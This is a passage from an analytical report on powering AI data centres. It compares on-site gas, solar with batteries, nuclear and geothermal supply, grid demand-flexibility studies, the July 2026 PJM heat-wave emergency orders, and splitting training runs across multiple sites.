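An order shows that a buyer has committed money to a machine. Nameplate capacity is the rated output of all the machines on a site. The load served is smaller because some machines are spare, and the computing load is smaller still because it excludes cooling and losses. At Shackelford's ratio of 2,582 MW of engines to 1,400 MW of computing, 75 GW of equipment would power about 41 GW of computers, and 3 GW of computers would need about 5.5 GW of equipment.

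Permits are a poor guide to what companies will build. The developer Nexus has applied for a permit for 5.23 GW at one Texas site but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 0.75 GW. Plans are even weaker evidence. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 American data centres, with 56 GW of capacity, that intended to generate their own power, but found specific equipment deals for only about two-thirds of them.

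Spencer and Singh used satellite images to follow 63 proposed on-site plants with a combined 50 GW of capacity. In February 2026, construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity. About a fifth was in site preparation or visibly under construction, and around 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier.

The forecasts still disagree after these conversions. Spencer and Singh expect on-site plants to cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity to 2030, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect them to power well over half of the new data centres from 2028. Some of the gap is due to timing, because the IEA published its forecast in April 2026 and customers ordered about 20 GW of the 75 GW in the second quarter of that year. The buyers include wealthy companies such as Microsoft, which signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site capacity in about the first eight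 months of 2026.

The rest of the gap comes from different expectations of how many orders will become working plants, and how soon. The IEA doubts that on-site power will be faster than the grid when many companies try it at once, because they all need turbines, permits and pipelines. SemiAnalysis argues that engine makers are expanding quickly and that utilities are late so often that a private plant is the safer choice. It acknowledges that some turbine buyers have no site for them, but says its 75 GW includes only orders it can match to AI projects.

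SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028 looks too high on its own figures. On-site power would have to more than triple in each of two years to go from 3 GW at the end of 2026 to more than 40 GW at the end of 2028, and almost everything now on order would have to be running by then. The IEA's range may be too low. If the 3 GW figure is right and the total then only doubles each year, on-site plants will serve more than 20 GW of demand during 2029. Even that growth would require most projects to avoid delays like those at Jupiter, where the buildings were ready before either the permit or the gas supply.

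## Solar, batteries and nuclear power for data centres

Developers who can't get a gas turbine or a pipeline can still buy solar panels, and a large solar farm can be built in about two years. But data centres also run at night and through cloudy weeks, so a solar farm that is a data centre's only power source needs a capacity several times the centre's demand and a very large battery. Nuclear plants run day and night, but few new ones can open before 2030, and many of the nuclear contracts AI companies have signed add no new supply.

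### A 1 GW site in the desert

A 1 GW data centre at full power uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Near Las Vegas, 5 GW of fixed panels produce about that much on an average day, according to Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025). The data centre uses roughly 7 GWh directly while the sun shines, and a 17 GWh battery supplies the other 17 hours. With another 1 GW of panels for less sunny days, the system meets 97% of demand over a year. The same equipment would meet 99% of demand in Muscat, Oman, but only 62% in Birmingham, England.

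The panels would cover about 25,000 acres (39 square miles), or 1.7 times the area of Manhattan. This uses the 4.17 acres per megawatt assumed in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500-megawatt design with 19.7 square miles of panels, the same area per gigawatt. The design's batteries take up less than 1% of the land.

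The cost depends heavily on where the developer buys. The American prices below are from S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026), in 2028 dollars. The world averages are from two International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) reports by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026). *24/7 renewables* gives the solar price for 2024, and *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* gives the battery price for 2025.

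| | World average prices | American prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 GW of panels | $4.2 billion ($708 per kW) | $6.7 billion ($1,118 per kW) |
| 17 GWh of batteries | $2.4 billion ($140 per kWh) | $3.6 billion ($210 per kWh) |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Per megawatt-hour, over 20 years at 7% interest | $74 | $114 |

The last row leaves out maintenance and ageing. The world prices seem about right, judging by the Al Dhafra complex in Abu Dhabi, which will combine 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW, for $5.94 billion. Even at American prices, the equipment would cost about a quarter as much as the data centre it supplies.

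### Why the last few per cent cost most

Nearly all of a battery's cost is fixed, so the cost of each stored megawatt-hour depends on how often the battery is used. pv magazine's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) reports Ember's estimate that storing a megawatt-hour for later use costs $65. If that is the cost for a battery that empties every night, a battery that empties on only five days a year costs about $4,700 per megawatt-hour. To get through its longest cloudy spell, a site has to buy many batteries that it rarely uses, or extra panels that it doesn't need for the rest of the year.

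IRENA's figures for China show how quickly the cost rises with reliability. Dardour and colleagues modelled 252 solar projects with batteries and reported the average lowest cost at several levels of reliability. The last column gives the cost of each additional megawatt-hour, calculated from those averages.

| Share of a constant load met | Lowest average cost per MWh | Cost of each extra MWh |
|---|---|---|
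| 90% | $30 | – |
| 95% | $34 | about $110 |
| 97% | $37 | about $180 |
| 99% | $46 | about $480 |

The extra costs are approximate because the averages are rounded and the cheapest project may differ between levels. The pattern is the same in Las Vegas, but prices are higher. According to the energy newsletter Volts, meeting 60% of a constant load there costs $65 per megawatt-hour, and meeting 97% costs $104, so each extra megawatt-hour between those two levels costs about $167.

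The cost of reliable solar power depends more on a site's worst week than on its yearly sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry location in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets almost the same amount of sun over the year. Solar power that met the full load in 99% of hours cost $210 per megawatt-hour in Colorado and $610 in California, because the Californian site's worst five days were much darker.

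Batteries are an expensive way to store energy for weeks or seasons. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes using surplus solar power to make hydrogen, storing it in underground salt caverns and turning it back into electricity when the batteries run out. For a 1 GW site, this would save $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone, or about $126 for every megawatt-hour the site uses. But few places have suitable caverns, and an AI company that needs power quickly can buy a gas engine or diesel generator instead.

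### What a small gas backup changes

If the 1 GW site got 90% of its energy from solar panels and batteries and 10% from simple gas turbines, it would emit about 0.45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. An efficient gas plant supplying the whole site would emit seven times as much.

The permit is also easier to get. At 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a gas plant that supplied the site all year would emit nearly 970 US tons, far above the 250-ton threshold. If an enforceable limit held the plant to 10% of that output, it would emit about 97 tons.

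However, the backup has to be almost as powerful as the data centre, because a cloudy week can leave the batteries empty. The developer still has to buy about 1 GW of generators, which would cost $1.7 billion to $2 billion for engines or aeroderivative turbines. The equipment shortage therefore still affects solar sites, but they can use inefficient machines, or diesel generators like those many data centres buy anyway, and schedule maintenance for sunny weeks.

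In 2024, researchers at the companies Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe modelled thousands of such combinations. They reported in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, published by North American Clean Energy, that electricity would cost $23 more per megawatt-hour than with gas alone if solar supplied 90% of it, and almost the same if solar supplied 44%. Paces and Scale Microgrids have a commercial interest in such projects.

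Prices have since moved in solar's favour. The world average battery price fell from $197 to about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. On a 17 GWh battery, that saves almost $1 billion, or about $11 per megawatt-hour. This is nearly half of the $23 premium. Gas turbines have become more expensive over the same period, so the premium has probably shrunk further. An American developer would save less if import tariffs or borrowing costs kept local battery prices high.

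### How much is two years' earlier opening worth?

The most detailed engineering study, by Newkirk and colleagues, modelled a site with 100,000 GPUs and a peak demand of about 131 megawatts at each of 4,317 US locations. Each power system had to supply the full load in at least 99% of hours. In West Texas, solar power with batteries cost $330 per megawatt-hour, or $270 if the whole site ran on direct current. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so that design avoids the equipment that converts it to alternating current and back. Some of the safety equipment it needs is not yet on the market.

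These prices are in 2022 dollars. Adding about 13% for inflation brings them to roughly $370 and $305. Cheaper batteries would lower them, but probably only by tens of dollars.

S&P Global estimated a cost of only $130 for a 627-megawatt site in the same region, with 2,705 megawatts of panels and a 903-megawatt battery that lasts ten hours. It sized the system for average conditions and warns that it would fall short in several days of dull weather or snow. Much of the gap between $130 and $305 is therefore the cost of making the supply reliable. The study by Newkirk and colleagues also allows for ageing panels and a replacement battery.

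On energy cost alone, solar power was rarely the cheapest option in the study. The result changed when Newkirk and colleagues counted the computing that a company loses while it waits for power. They valued an hour of computing on one H100 chip at its rental price of $2.40. In that hour, the chip and its share of the cooling use about one kilowatt-hour, which costs 27 cents from the direct-current system in West Texas, so the computing is worth about nine times as much as the electricity. A year's delay at a 1 GW site would cost about $16 billion in lost rent.

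Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a solar site takes two years to build, a site with gas turbines takes four, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five. On those assumptions, direct-current solar was the cheapest option in 85% of locations. If the gas plant took only three years, solar was cheapest in 55% of locations and gas in 35%.

The 85% is a share of the mapped area, most of which is not where developers want to build. The model also counts the chips' full rental price as a cost for every hour of delay, although a company could buy its chips later or install them elsewhere. The most serious omission is piston engines, which Newkirk and colleagues leave for future work. Engines usually take less than a year to install after delivery, so solar could lose its speed advantage where they are available.

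The calculation is more useful for deciding how reliable an off-grid site should be. In the model, raising the share of hours with full power from 90% to 99% was worth about $200 per megawatt-hour in extra computing, more than it cost in nearly every climate. Raising it further to 99.9% was not worth the cost in any climate. An AI company that builds a solar site should therefore accept some interruptions or buy a backup generator rather than add more batteries.

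### Projects and the pace of building

Nobody has shown that an off-grid solar site works at the scale AI companies want. Reinhardt, whose company works on such systems, knew of no data centre that ran this way in August 2025. The cloud company Crusoe had already started a small off-grid site with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. A 500-megawatt site would have about five million panels, and Reinhardt thinks the software to run such a site reliably does not exist.

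Google is investing in solar power and batteries for data centres that stay connected to the grid. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect Power for $4.75 billion plus debt. Intersect develops large solar farms and batteries and was already planning to build them beside Google's data centres. The purchase gives Google more control over when new power plants open, but it does not show that a data centre can run on solar power alone.

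The IEA also reports that a data-centre operator has ordered the largest battery project ever by stored energy, four times the size of the previous record. This appears to be Google's agreement with the utility Xcel Energy in Minnesota for a 300 MW battery that can run at full power for 100 hours. The battery would store 30 GWh, enough to help through several windless or cloudy days, but it could supply less than a third of a 1 GW site's demand at any moment.

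The pace of installation limits solar power for data centres more than land does. The 2024 study found enough suitable land in the American Southwest for 1,200 GW of off-grid systems, 95% of it privately owned, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). But each gigawatt of demand takes 6 GW of panels to supply around the clock, so the record 30 GW that American developers built in 2024 would supply only 5 GW of data centres, about a quarter of the data centre capacity the country is adding in 2026. Solar power can supply more sites if each gets only part of its energy from panels.

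### Yearly contracts and hourly supply

Technology companies often say renewable energy powers their data centres. Most of these statements are based on power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy a plant's output at a fixed price. In 2025, data-centre companies signed PPAs for more than 40 TWh of renewable electricity a year. Spencer and Singh expect the electricity bought under such contracts to equal half of commercial data centres' demand by 2027.

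A power purchase agreement usually matches a year's purchases to a year's use. Suppose the owner of a 1 GW data centre contracts for 4.2 GW of solar panels, which produce 8.76 TWh a year, as much as the site uses. At noon in June the panels may produce 4 GW, of which the site uses 1 GW and other customers use the rest. After dark the site takes 1 GW from the grid, perhaps from gas or coal plants. If the panels cover the whole load for an average of nine hours a day (an illustrative figure), they supply only 38% of the site's electricity at the time it is needed, although the yearly totals match.

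The contract may still give a developer the guaranteed income to build a solar farm that banks would not otherwise finance, and the farm's output then saves fuel elsewhere. But the farm may be in a different region from the data centre, and on a winter evening the grid needs as much firm capacity for the data centre as it would without the contract.

Google and Microsoft aim to match their electricity use with low-emission supply hour by hour by 2030. The IEA calculates that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of hourly demand for about the same cost as an ordinary yearly contract, and that nearly complete matching costs more. A proposed revision of the GHG Protocol, the main standard for corporate emissions reports, would require companies to use hourly and local matching for claims based on contracts.

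### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants suit a constant load well, but a single reactor has to stop for weeks to refuel, and a data centre that depends on one needs the grid or another plant in the meantime. The larger problem is that headlines about nuclear deals add together contracts that have very different effects on supply:

| Deal | Capacity | New supply |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Talen, existing Susquehanna plant | up to 1,920 MW | none |
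| Meta and Vistra, existing plants with upgrades | about 2,600 MW | about 433 MW, in the early 2030s |
| Microsoft and Constellation, restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1 | 835 MW | 835 MW, planned for 2027 |
| Google and NextEra, restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa | about 615 MW | about 615 MW, planned for early 2029 |
| Small modular reactors for data centres, all announcements | 45 GW | first units around 2030 |

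When Amazon buys electricity from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, the plant's previous customers have to get theirs elsewhere on the PJM grid, which is already short of firm capacity. A contract can instead preserve supply if the plant would otherwise close. Meta's 2025 contract with Constellation for the Clinton plant in Illinois may do this, because it starts when a state subsidy ends.

Restarting closed reactors adds supply, but there are few candidates because owners have dismantled most closed American reactors or let them deteriorate too far. Besides the two in the table, Holtec has been working to restart the 800-megawatt Palisades plant in Michigan. In August 2025 regulators cleared it to load fuel, but it missed its target of running by the end of that year. Its output is to go to rural electricity cooperatives, not to a data centre. Together, the three plants have a capacity of about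 2.2 GW and would generate roughly 18 TWh a year.

Spencer and Singh expect the world's nuclear plants to supply data centres with nearly 120 TWh in 2030, up from about 75 TWh now. Even if data centres got all the output of the three restarts, most of that increase would have to come from reactors already running or under construction.

Small modular reactors would each generate up to about 300 MW, and their makers hope to build most of the parts in factories. The capacity announced for data centres rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by January 2026. Supplying 45 GW would take at least 150 reactors. The agreements range from firm purchase contracts to non-binding memoranda of understanding. An announcement by the start-up Deep Fission covers 12.5 GW for data centres and other large users, and may account for more than half of the latest increase. The IEA expects the first commercial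 units around 2030, so these reactors could be an important source of electricity for AI in the late 2030s but will supply almost none of the demand forecast for 2030.

### Geothermal power

Geothermal plants use underground heat to drive a turbine and, like reactors, can run day and night. Conventional plants need natural reservoirs of hot water or steam, which are rare. Newer designs drill into hot, dry rock and circulate water through it, so they could work in many more places.

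The contracts are still small. In 2026 Google agreed to buy up to 150 megawatts from new plants by Ormat Technologies, and Meta has a contract for up to 150 megawatts from Sage Geosystems, which planned to start the first phase in 2027. Together, the two contracts would supply less than a third of the power needed by a 1-gigawatt data centre.

### Are solar and batteries faster and cheaper than gas?

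*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) argues that solar, wind and storage are "far faster and cheaper" than new gas or nuclear plants. Lovins points out that they made up 93% of the capacity the United States was adding in 2025, and that renewables add as much capacity worldwide in two days as nuclear power adds in a year. CSIS and SemiAnalysis put more weight on firm supply, meaning power that is available whenever it is needed. The 93% figure does not resolve that concern, because it measures rated capacity, and only a small part of a solar farm's rated capacity is firm.

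Lovins is right that solar with batteries can be built faster than reactors and large gas turbines. If a developer with permitted land starts a solar farm with batteries now, it could open around the end of 2028, while a large turbine ordered now would start running in the early 2030s. His case is weaker against small gas machines. SemiAnalysis counts 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier, and finds that makers of piston engines have gained most.

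Whether solar power is cheaper than gas depends on the place and on how much reliability the buyer wants. In West Texas, S&P Global's solar system costs more than twice as much as a combined-cycle gas plant, $130 per megawatt-hour against $61, before any tax credits. The region has some of the best sun in the country but also some of the cheapest gas. Near Las Vegas, IRENA puts solar power that meets 95% of a constant load at $113, close to the $102 it gives for a new American gas plant. It projects that the solar price will fall to $77 by 2030. If gas prices and turbine costs stay the same, Lovins's claim about cost would then hold in Nevada but not in West Texas. IRENA cautions that its projections show technical potential, and that American costs have recently levelled off or risen.

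In northern Virginia and Ohio, CSIS and SemiAnalysis have the better argument until at least 2030. Winters there are cloudy, land near the data centres is expensive, and PJM's winter demand peaks around dawn. A new solar farm there would save fuel but do little to help another data centre connect.

A fuel backup makes solar power competitive in many more places. Brown (2026) calculates in *Solar and batteries can power the world* that, at 2030 costs, solar panels and batteries could supply 90% of a constant demand where 80% of the world's people live, for less than €80 per megawatt-hour including the backup. Lovins proposes building data centres and new renewable plants beside gas plants that seldom run. These gas plants already have grid connections and can supply power when it is dark, so the data centres don't have to wait for new turbines. The arrangement would fail on a cloudy day when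 the grid also needs the gas plant, unless the data centre could cut its demand for a few hours.

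## Moving AI computing in time and place

A data centre that can cut its demand for a few hours can use power plants and wires that are idle for most of the year. Training runs can pause, and some work can move to another region. How much this helps depends on how often the grid needs data centres to make these cuts, how long the cuts last, and whether their owners will agree to them.

### Room outside the peak

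*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much new demand could use the capacity that power companies build for a few peak hours. The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of US peak demand. Average demand was 53% of the peak.

For each area, they treated the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years as the most the grid could serve. They added a constant new load to every hour and counted the energy above that limit, which the new users would have to give up. They then found the new load at which this lost energy averaged a chosen share of what the new users could consume in a year.

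Most of the resulting cuts are partial. Suppose the limit is 100 GW and the new data centres need 10 GW. When other customers use 90 GW or less, the data centres run normally. When other customers use 95 GW, the data centres have to cut their power by half, and they have to switch off only if that other use reaches 100 GW.

| Energy given up | New load that fits | Hours with some cut, per year | Average length of a cut |
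|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

PJM had the most room for new load, about 13 GW at the lowest rate and 18 GW at 0.5%. Areas with sharp seasonal peaks could generally take more new load relative to their size than areas with steadier demand.

Norris and colleagues call this a first-order estimate. They left out transmission, so a site could overload a local line even when the region has plenty of generation. They also ignored how quickly power plants can start and change their output. They used peak demand to identify the risky hours, but on a grid with a lot of solar power the worst shortage may come later in the day. However, they gave no credit for reserves above the historical peak, which makes the estimate too low. They warn that the country would still need new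 peaking plants and a larger grid.

The 76 GW is also a total for all new demand, and growth since 2024 has used some of it. Without emergency cuts, demand in PJM would have reached a record 168.2 GW on 2 July 2026, according to preliminary figures in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026). That is above any limit the study could have set for PJM, because the previous record was 165.6 GW, in 2006. A data centre connected on the study's terms would have had to switch off completely during that peak hour.

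Even so, a modest amount of flexibility would close PJM's 6.8 GW capacity shortfall. Each gigawatt removed from its forecast peak for 2028/29 lowers the capacity it needs by about 0.94 GW (156.0 ÷ 166.0), so data centres would have to reliably cut their demand by 7.2 GW at the peak.

In a later report, *Data Centers and Generation Capacity over the Next Decade*, Duke's Nicholas Institute found that flexibility could significantly reduce the new generating capacity data centres need over five to ten years. That new capacity would include more renewables and less gas.

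### What a 1 GW site gives up

A 1 GW site running at full power uses 8,760 GWh a year. At the lowest rate in the study, it would give up 0.25% of that, or about 22 GWh.

In the study, the cuts are spread over 85 hours a year and take about a quarter of the site's power on average. Epoch AI describes this as throttling the chips for 22 hours a year, which is correct only if the whole site switches off each time. If each cut lasts 1.7 hours, there would be about 50 cuts a year, of 0.44 GWh each.

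The size of the battery needed to cover the cuts depends on the largest single cut and hardly at all on the yearly total. The costs below use the American battery price of $210 per kilowatt-hour and leave out charging losses.

| How the 22 GWh is spread | Battery needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cuts of 1.7 hours, a quarter of the load | 0.44 GWh | $92 million |
| 13 cuts of 1.7 hours, the whole load | 1.7 GWh | $360 million |
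| 5 or 6 cuts of 4 hours, the whole load | 4 GWh | $840 million |
| One cut of 22 hours, the whole load | 22 GWh | $4.6 billion |

The first row describes an average event in an average year, so a developer should not use it to size a battery. New England nearly ran short of power during two weeks of extreme cold in the winter of 2017–18. A battery could cover the worst hours of such a spell only if the grid had enough spare power between those hours to recharge it.

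### Ways to cut demand

A site can use less grid electricity by computing less or by getting some of its power elsewhere. The table compares the costs of cutting grid use by 22 GWh a year.

| Method | Cost at a 1 GW site | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or slow the chips | about $40 million a year in lost computing | Live requests cannot wait |
| Move the work elsewhere | small, if the other site has idle chips | Few companies keep expensive chips idle |
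| Batteries | $92 million to $4.6 billion to buy | They run down in a long event |
| Diesel generators already on site | about $7 million a year in fuel | Air pollution and permits |

The first figure is 0.25% of the roughly $16 billion a year that a 1 GW site would earn at the chip rental prices Newkirk and colleagues used. The diesel figure assumes an illustrative 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Training is the easiest work to pause, because developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and can restart from it. Operators can also lower the chips' voltage and clock speed, which saves power but slows the work. Live requests are harder to pause. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that training accounts for about 30% of a model's yearly energy use and answering requests for about 60%, and the share for requests has since grown. Pausing training could therefore provide an average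 power cut of a quarter, but not the cuts of more than half needed for a dozen or so hours a year, unless some of the requests were batch jobs that could also wait.

Moving work to another region helps only if that region is not short of power at the same time. In the heat wave of July 2026, demand peaked in the Midwest on 30 June and in PJM two days later, which would have left time to move jobs between them. Storrow (2026) reported in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*, however, that New York peaked on the same evening as PJM.

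Batteries are worth buying to cover short power cuts. Each gigawatt-hour of storage costs about $20 million a year when spread over 20 years at 7% interest, so a battery of up to 2 GWh costs less than losing $40 million of computing. Beyond that size, pausing the chips is cheaper unless the battery also provides enough value in other ways, such as smoothing swings in the site's load.

Diesel generators can run for as long as fuel deliveries continue, and many data centres already own them. But regulators generally permit them only as backup for outages, and their exhaust pollutes the air nearby. In 2023, Virginia's environmental regulators dropped a plan that would have let data centres rely on them when the grid was short of power.

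### Trials of flexible computing

For nearly two decades, researchers have considered data centres good candidates for flexible demand. In 2012 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centres could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Few joined the programmes that pay electricity users to do this, because the payments were small and the data centres' own customers could claim penalties for interrupted service.

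*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes the first field trial on a working AI cluster, which the start-up Emerald AI ran in Phoenix, Arizona. The company's software slowed or paused less urgent jobs on 256 GPUs, cutting the cluster's power by 25% for three hours while the jobs still met their service targets. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) also cites this result.

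In a later trial, Emerald AI, EPRI, Nvidia, Oracle and the utility National Grid tested faster responses as well as long ones on a 130-kilowatt GPU cluster. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the cluster could reduce its load quickly and hold a reduction, while protecting high-priority jobs throughout.

A cut of 25% for three hours closely matches the average event in the Duke study. But a 1 GW site is about 7,700 times as large as the second cluster, and Emerald AI has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the software. The trials show that the method works on real chips, though they are much weaker evidence that it would work across a whole campus, where a single training run may occupy most of the machines and leave few low-priority jobs to pause.

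Larger users have cut their load in practice. Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several American regions, Europe and Taiwan. In Texas, bitcoin miners had registered more than 750 megawatts of load that the grid operator could adjust, and one mining company at times cut its demand by 95%. In one month, it earned more from these cuts than from mining. These examples suggest that such cuts are technically feasible, but an AI company loses far more than a miner when its machines stop.

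### The heat wave of July 2026

The US Energy Department tried to bring data centres' backup generators into use during the July heat wave. The grid operator PJM asked the department for an emergency order on 27 June and received it three days later. In its request, PJM (2026) asked the department to make clear that utilities could disconnect large users from the grid to get the generators running.

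The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended that authority to 7 July. PJM could order the generators to run only as a last resort, just before or during an emergency severe enough for it to cut off ordinary customers. Hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment plants and similar users were exempt.

On the evening of 2 July, PJM came close to ordering large users to switch to backup power. Breakdowns had taken 18.1 GW of generation out of service, compared with a seasonal norm of 12.8 GW. PJM warned large users around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but it never gave the order. Hanson reports that customers PJM pays to cut their use had reduced demand by about 6.1 GW, which was enough to avoid the switch.

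Some diesel generators ran anyway. EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) reports smoke rising from a Digital Realty data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, over the holiday weekend. The department issued similar orders for PJM in mid-July and for the Southwest Power Pool, a grid in the central states, at the end of the month. The department estimates that the country has 35 GW of backup generation, according to T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026). The orders do not make it easier to connect new data centres, because the July order for PJM ruled out counting the generators as capacity.

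An accident three weeks later tested the equipment better. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July, a transmission line fault in the area served by Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, caused about 3.8 GW of load to switch to backup power at once. According to Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), it was the largest such event PJM had experienced. The load probably switched because of how users' equipment responds to a dip in voltage. Most of the load was probably data centres.

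The event showed that several gigawatts of demand can leave the grid almost instantly. When that happens without warning, power plants are suddenly generating too much, and voltage and frequency can rise faster than operators can correct them. A planned cut therefore has to be gradual, and so does the sites' return to the grid.

### Who can require a cut?

Texas has the clearest requirement. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, applies to users of at least 75 megawatts that connect after 2025. They must have equipment that lets the grid operator have them cut off when it would otherwise have to black out other customers.

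PJM has not managed to impose anything comparable. Its members voted down every option for mandatory cuts on 30 June, two days before the record peak, according to the newsletter Keel Infra (2026). In October, FERC rejected PJM's own plan for such cuts, which leaves the matter largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Howland reports that some of the proposals grid operators filed in November concern flexible load.

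For now, most data centres outside Texas that accept cuts to their power will do so by contract, usually in return for connecting before the utility finishes its upgrades.

### Are the chips too valuable to switch off?

Nobody who has spent $40 billion on an AI data centre will let it stand idle if the only reward is a lower power bill. A 1 GW site earning $16 billion a year makes about $1,800 for each megawatt-hour it uses. Keel Infra reported that wholesale prices near northern Virginia's data centres passed $1,500 per megawatt-hour during the July heat wave. Even then, the owner of such a site would have made more money by continuing to compute.

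Accepting power cuts can pay off if it lets a site open sooner. Giving up 0.25% of its energy costs the site $40 million a year, while opening a year earlier is worth about $16 billion. Even at the study's highest rate, 5%, the cuts would cost $800 million a year, so one year gained would pay for 20 years of them. The comparison does not depend on the rental price, because the cost of the cuts and the cost of delay both rise in proportion to what a company earns from its chips.

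Pausing is also cheap compared with new generation. PJM's members backed a price of up to $555 per megawatt per day for PJM's emergency purchase of capacity. At the maximum price, a gigawatt costs about $200 million a year, five times as much as the lost computing.

So the chips' value gives existing sites with guaranteed service good reason to refuse interruptions, and new sites good reason to accept them. The contract is a harder problem, because a lender will want to know the maximum number of hours a utility can interrupt supply, and an open-ended right to do so could cost far more than $40 million. Two Californian utilities already limit interruptions to 180 hours a year or ten events a month for customers on one type of contract. The 180-hour limit would just cover the 177 hours in the Duke study's 0.5% case. Many data centres are also rented to several tenants, and a landlord who signs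 such a contract does not control the tenants' computing.

### One training run at 23 sites

Companies can also build in several places from the start, so that no single grid has to supply an enormous site. Epoch AI worked out how to divide a 10 GW training run, which would need about 3.7 million GPUs. It mentions a dozen sites in its summary, but its detailed design has 23, spread from Illinois to Georgia, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them in a ring.

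The difficulty is that the sites have to combine their results after every batch of training data. The run in the example lasts 100 days and takes 1.8 million steps, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second:

- Light takes 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre.
- The model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, sending an update for all of them takes 0.19 seconds on a link that carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second.
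- The total is just under 0.22 seconds.

Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but that is affordable over land. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, excluding chips.

The design's weak point is its power supply, which relies on plants that have spare capacity because they mostly run at peak times. One in Maryland produces only 2% of what it could in a year. On a hot afternoon the grid would need that plant's power, so the data centre beside it would have to cut its demand, and the same heat wave could affect several of the 23 sites. Epoch AI itself doubts that these particular plants could spare so much power.

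A network of 23 sites also has more parts that can fail, and its owner needs permits in many places, including for fibre that crosses state lines. A future training method might require more communication than the links can carry.

Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. But Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because they are simpler to run, and to spread a training run widely only when they cannot get enough power in one place. It expects such shortages partly because it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. That reason has weakened, because Texas has since approved 2.6 GW of engines for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County.

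## Electrification of the wider economy

Cars, heating systems and factories are switching from fuel to electricity while AI companies build their data centres. These new uses compete with AI for power plants, transformers and workers. They also give equipment manufacturers a reason to expand, and were expected to increase the world's electricity supply by far more than AI needs.

### Electricity's share of final energy

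Final energy is the energy that reaches users, such as petrol in a tank, gas in a boiler or electricity at a socket. It excludes the heat lost in power plants, so electricity's share of final energy is larger than its one-sixth share of total energy supply. That larger share was 21% in 2025 and should reach 24% in 2030, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. Enerdata's *Share of electricity in total final energy consumption* puts it slightly higher, at just over 22%, up from 17.8% in 2010.

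Electricity supplies 49% of final energy in Norway, which has plentiful hydropower, but only 31% in Japan and 29% in China. The American share has stayed at around 22% since 2010, while China's has risen by nine percentage points.

At the COP31 climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, a group of countries endorsed a pledge to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use from around 23% to 35% by 2035, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026). The conference itself did not adopt the goal. Joule Post's *COP31 35-by-35 Pledge Aims for 35% Electricity by 2035* (2026) reports that the IEA expects the share to reach only 28% under current policies, and that reaching 35% would require it to rise four times as fast as it has since 2010. The head of the IEA told Evans that the Hormuz crisis was "turbocharging" electrification, and many governments now see electrification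 as a way to depend less on imported fuel.

### Why electric machines need less energy

A petrol or diesel engine turns only 20% to 30% of its fuel's energy into motion and loses most of the rest as heat. An electric car turns 75% to 90% of its electricity into motion, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, an international coalition that studies how to cut emissions from energy. Suppose a petrol car burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres, and each litre contains about 9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy:

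- Fuel burned: 7 × 9 = 63 kWh.
- Energy that moves the car, at 25% efficiency: 63 × 0.25 = about 16 kWh.
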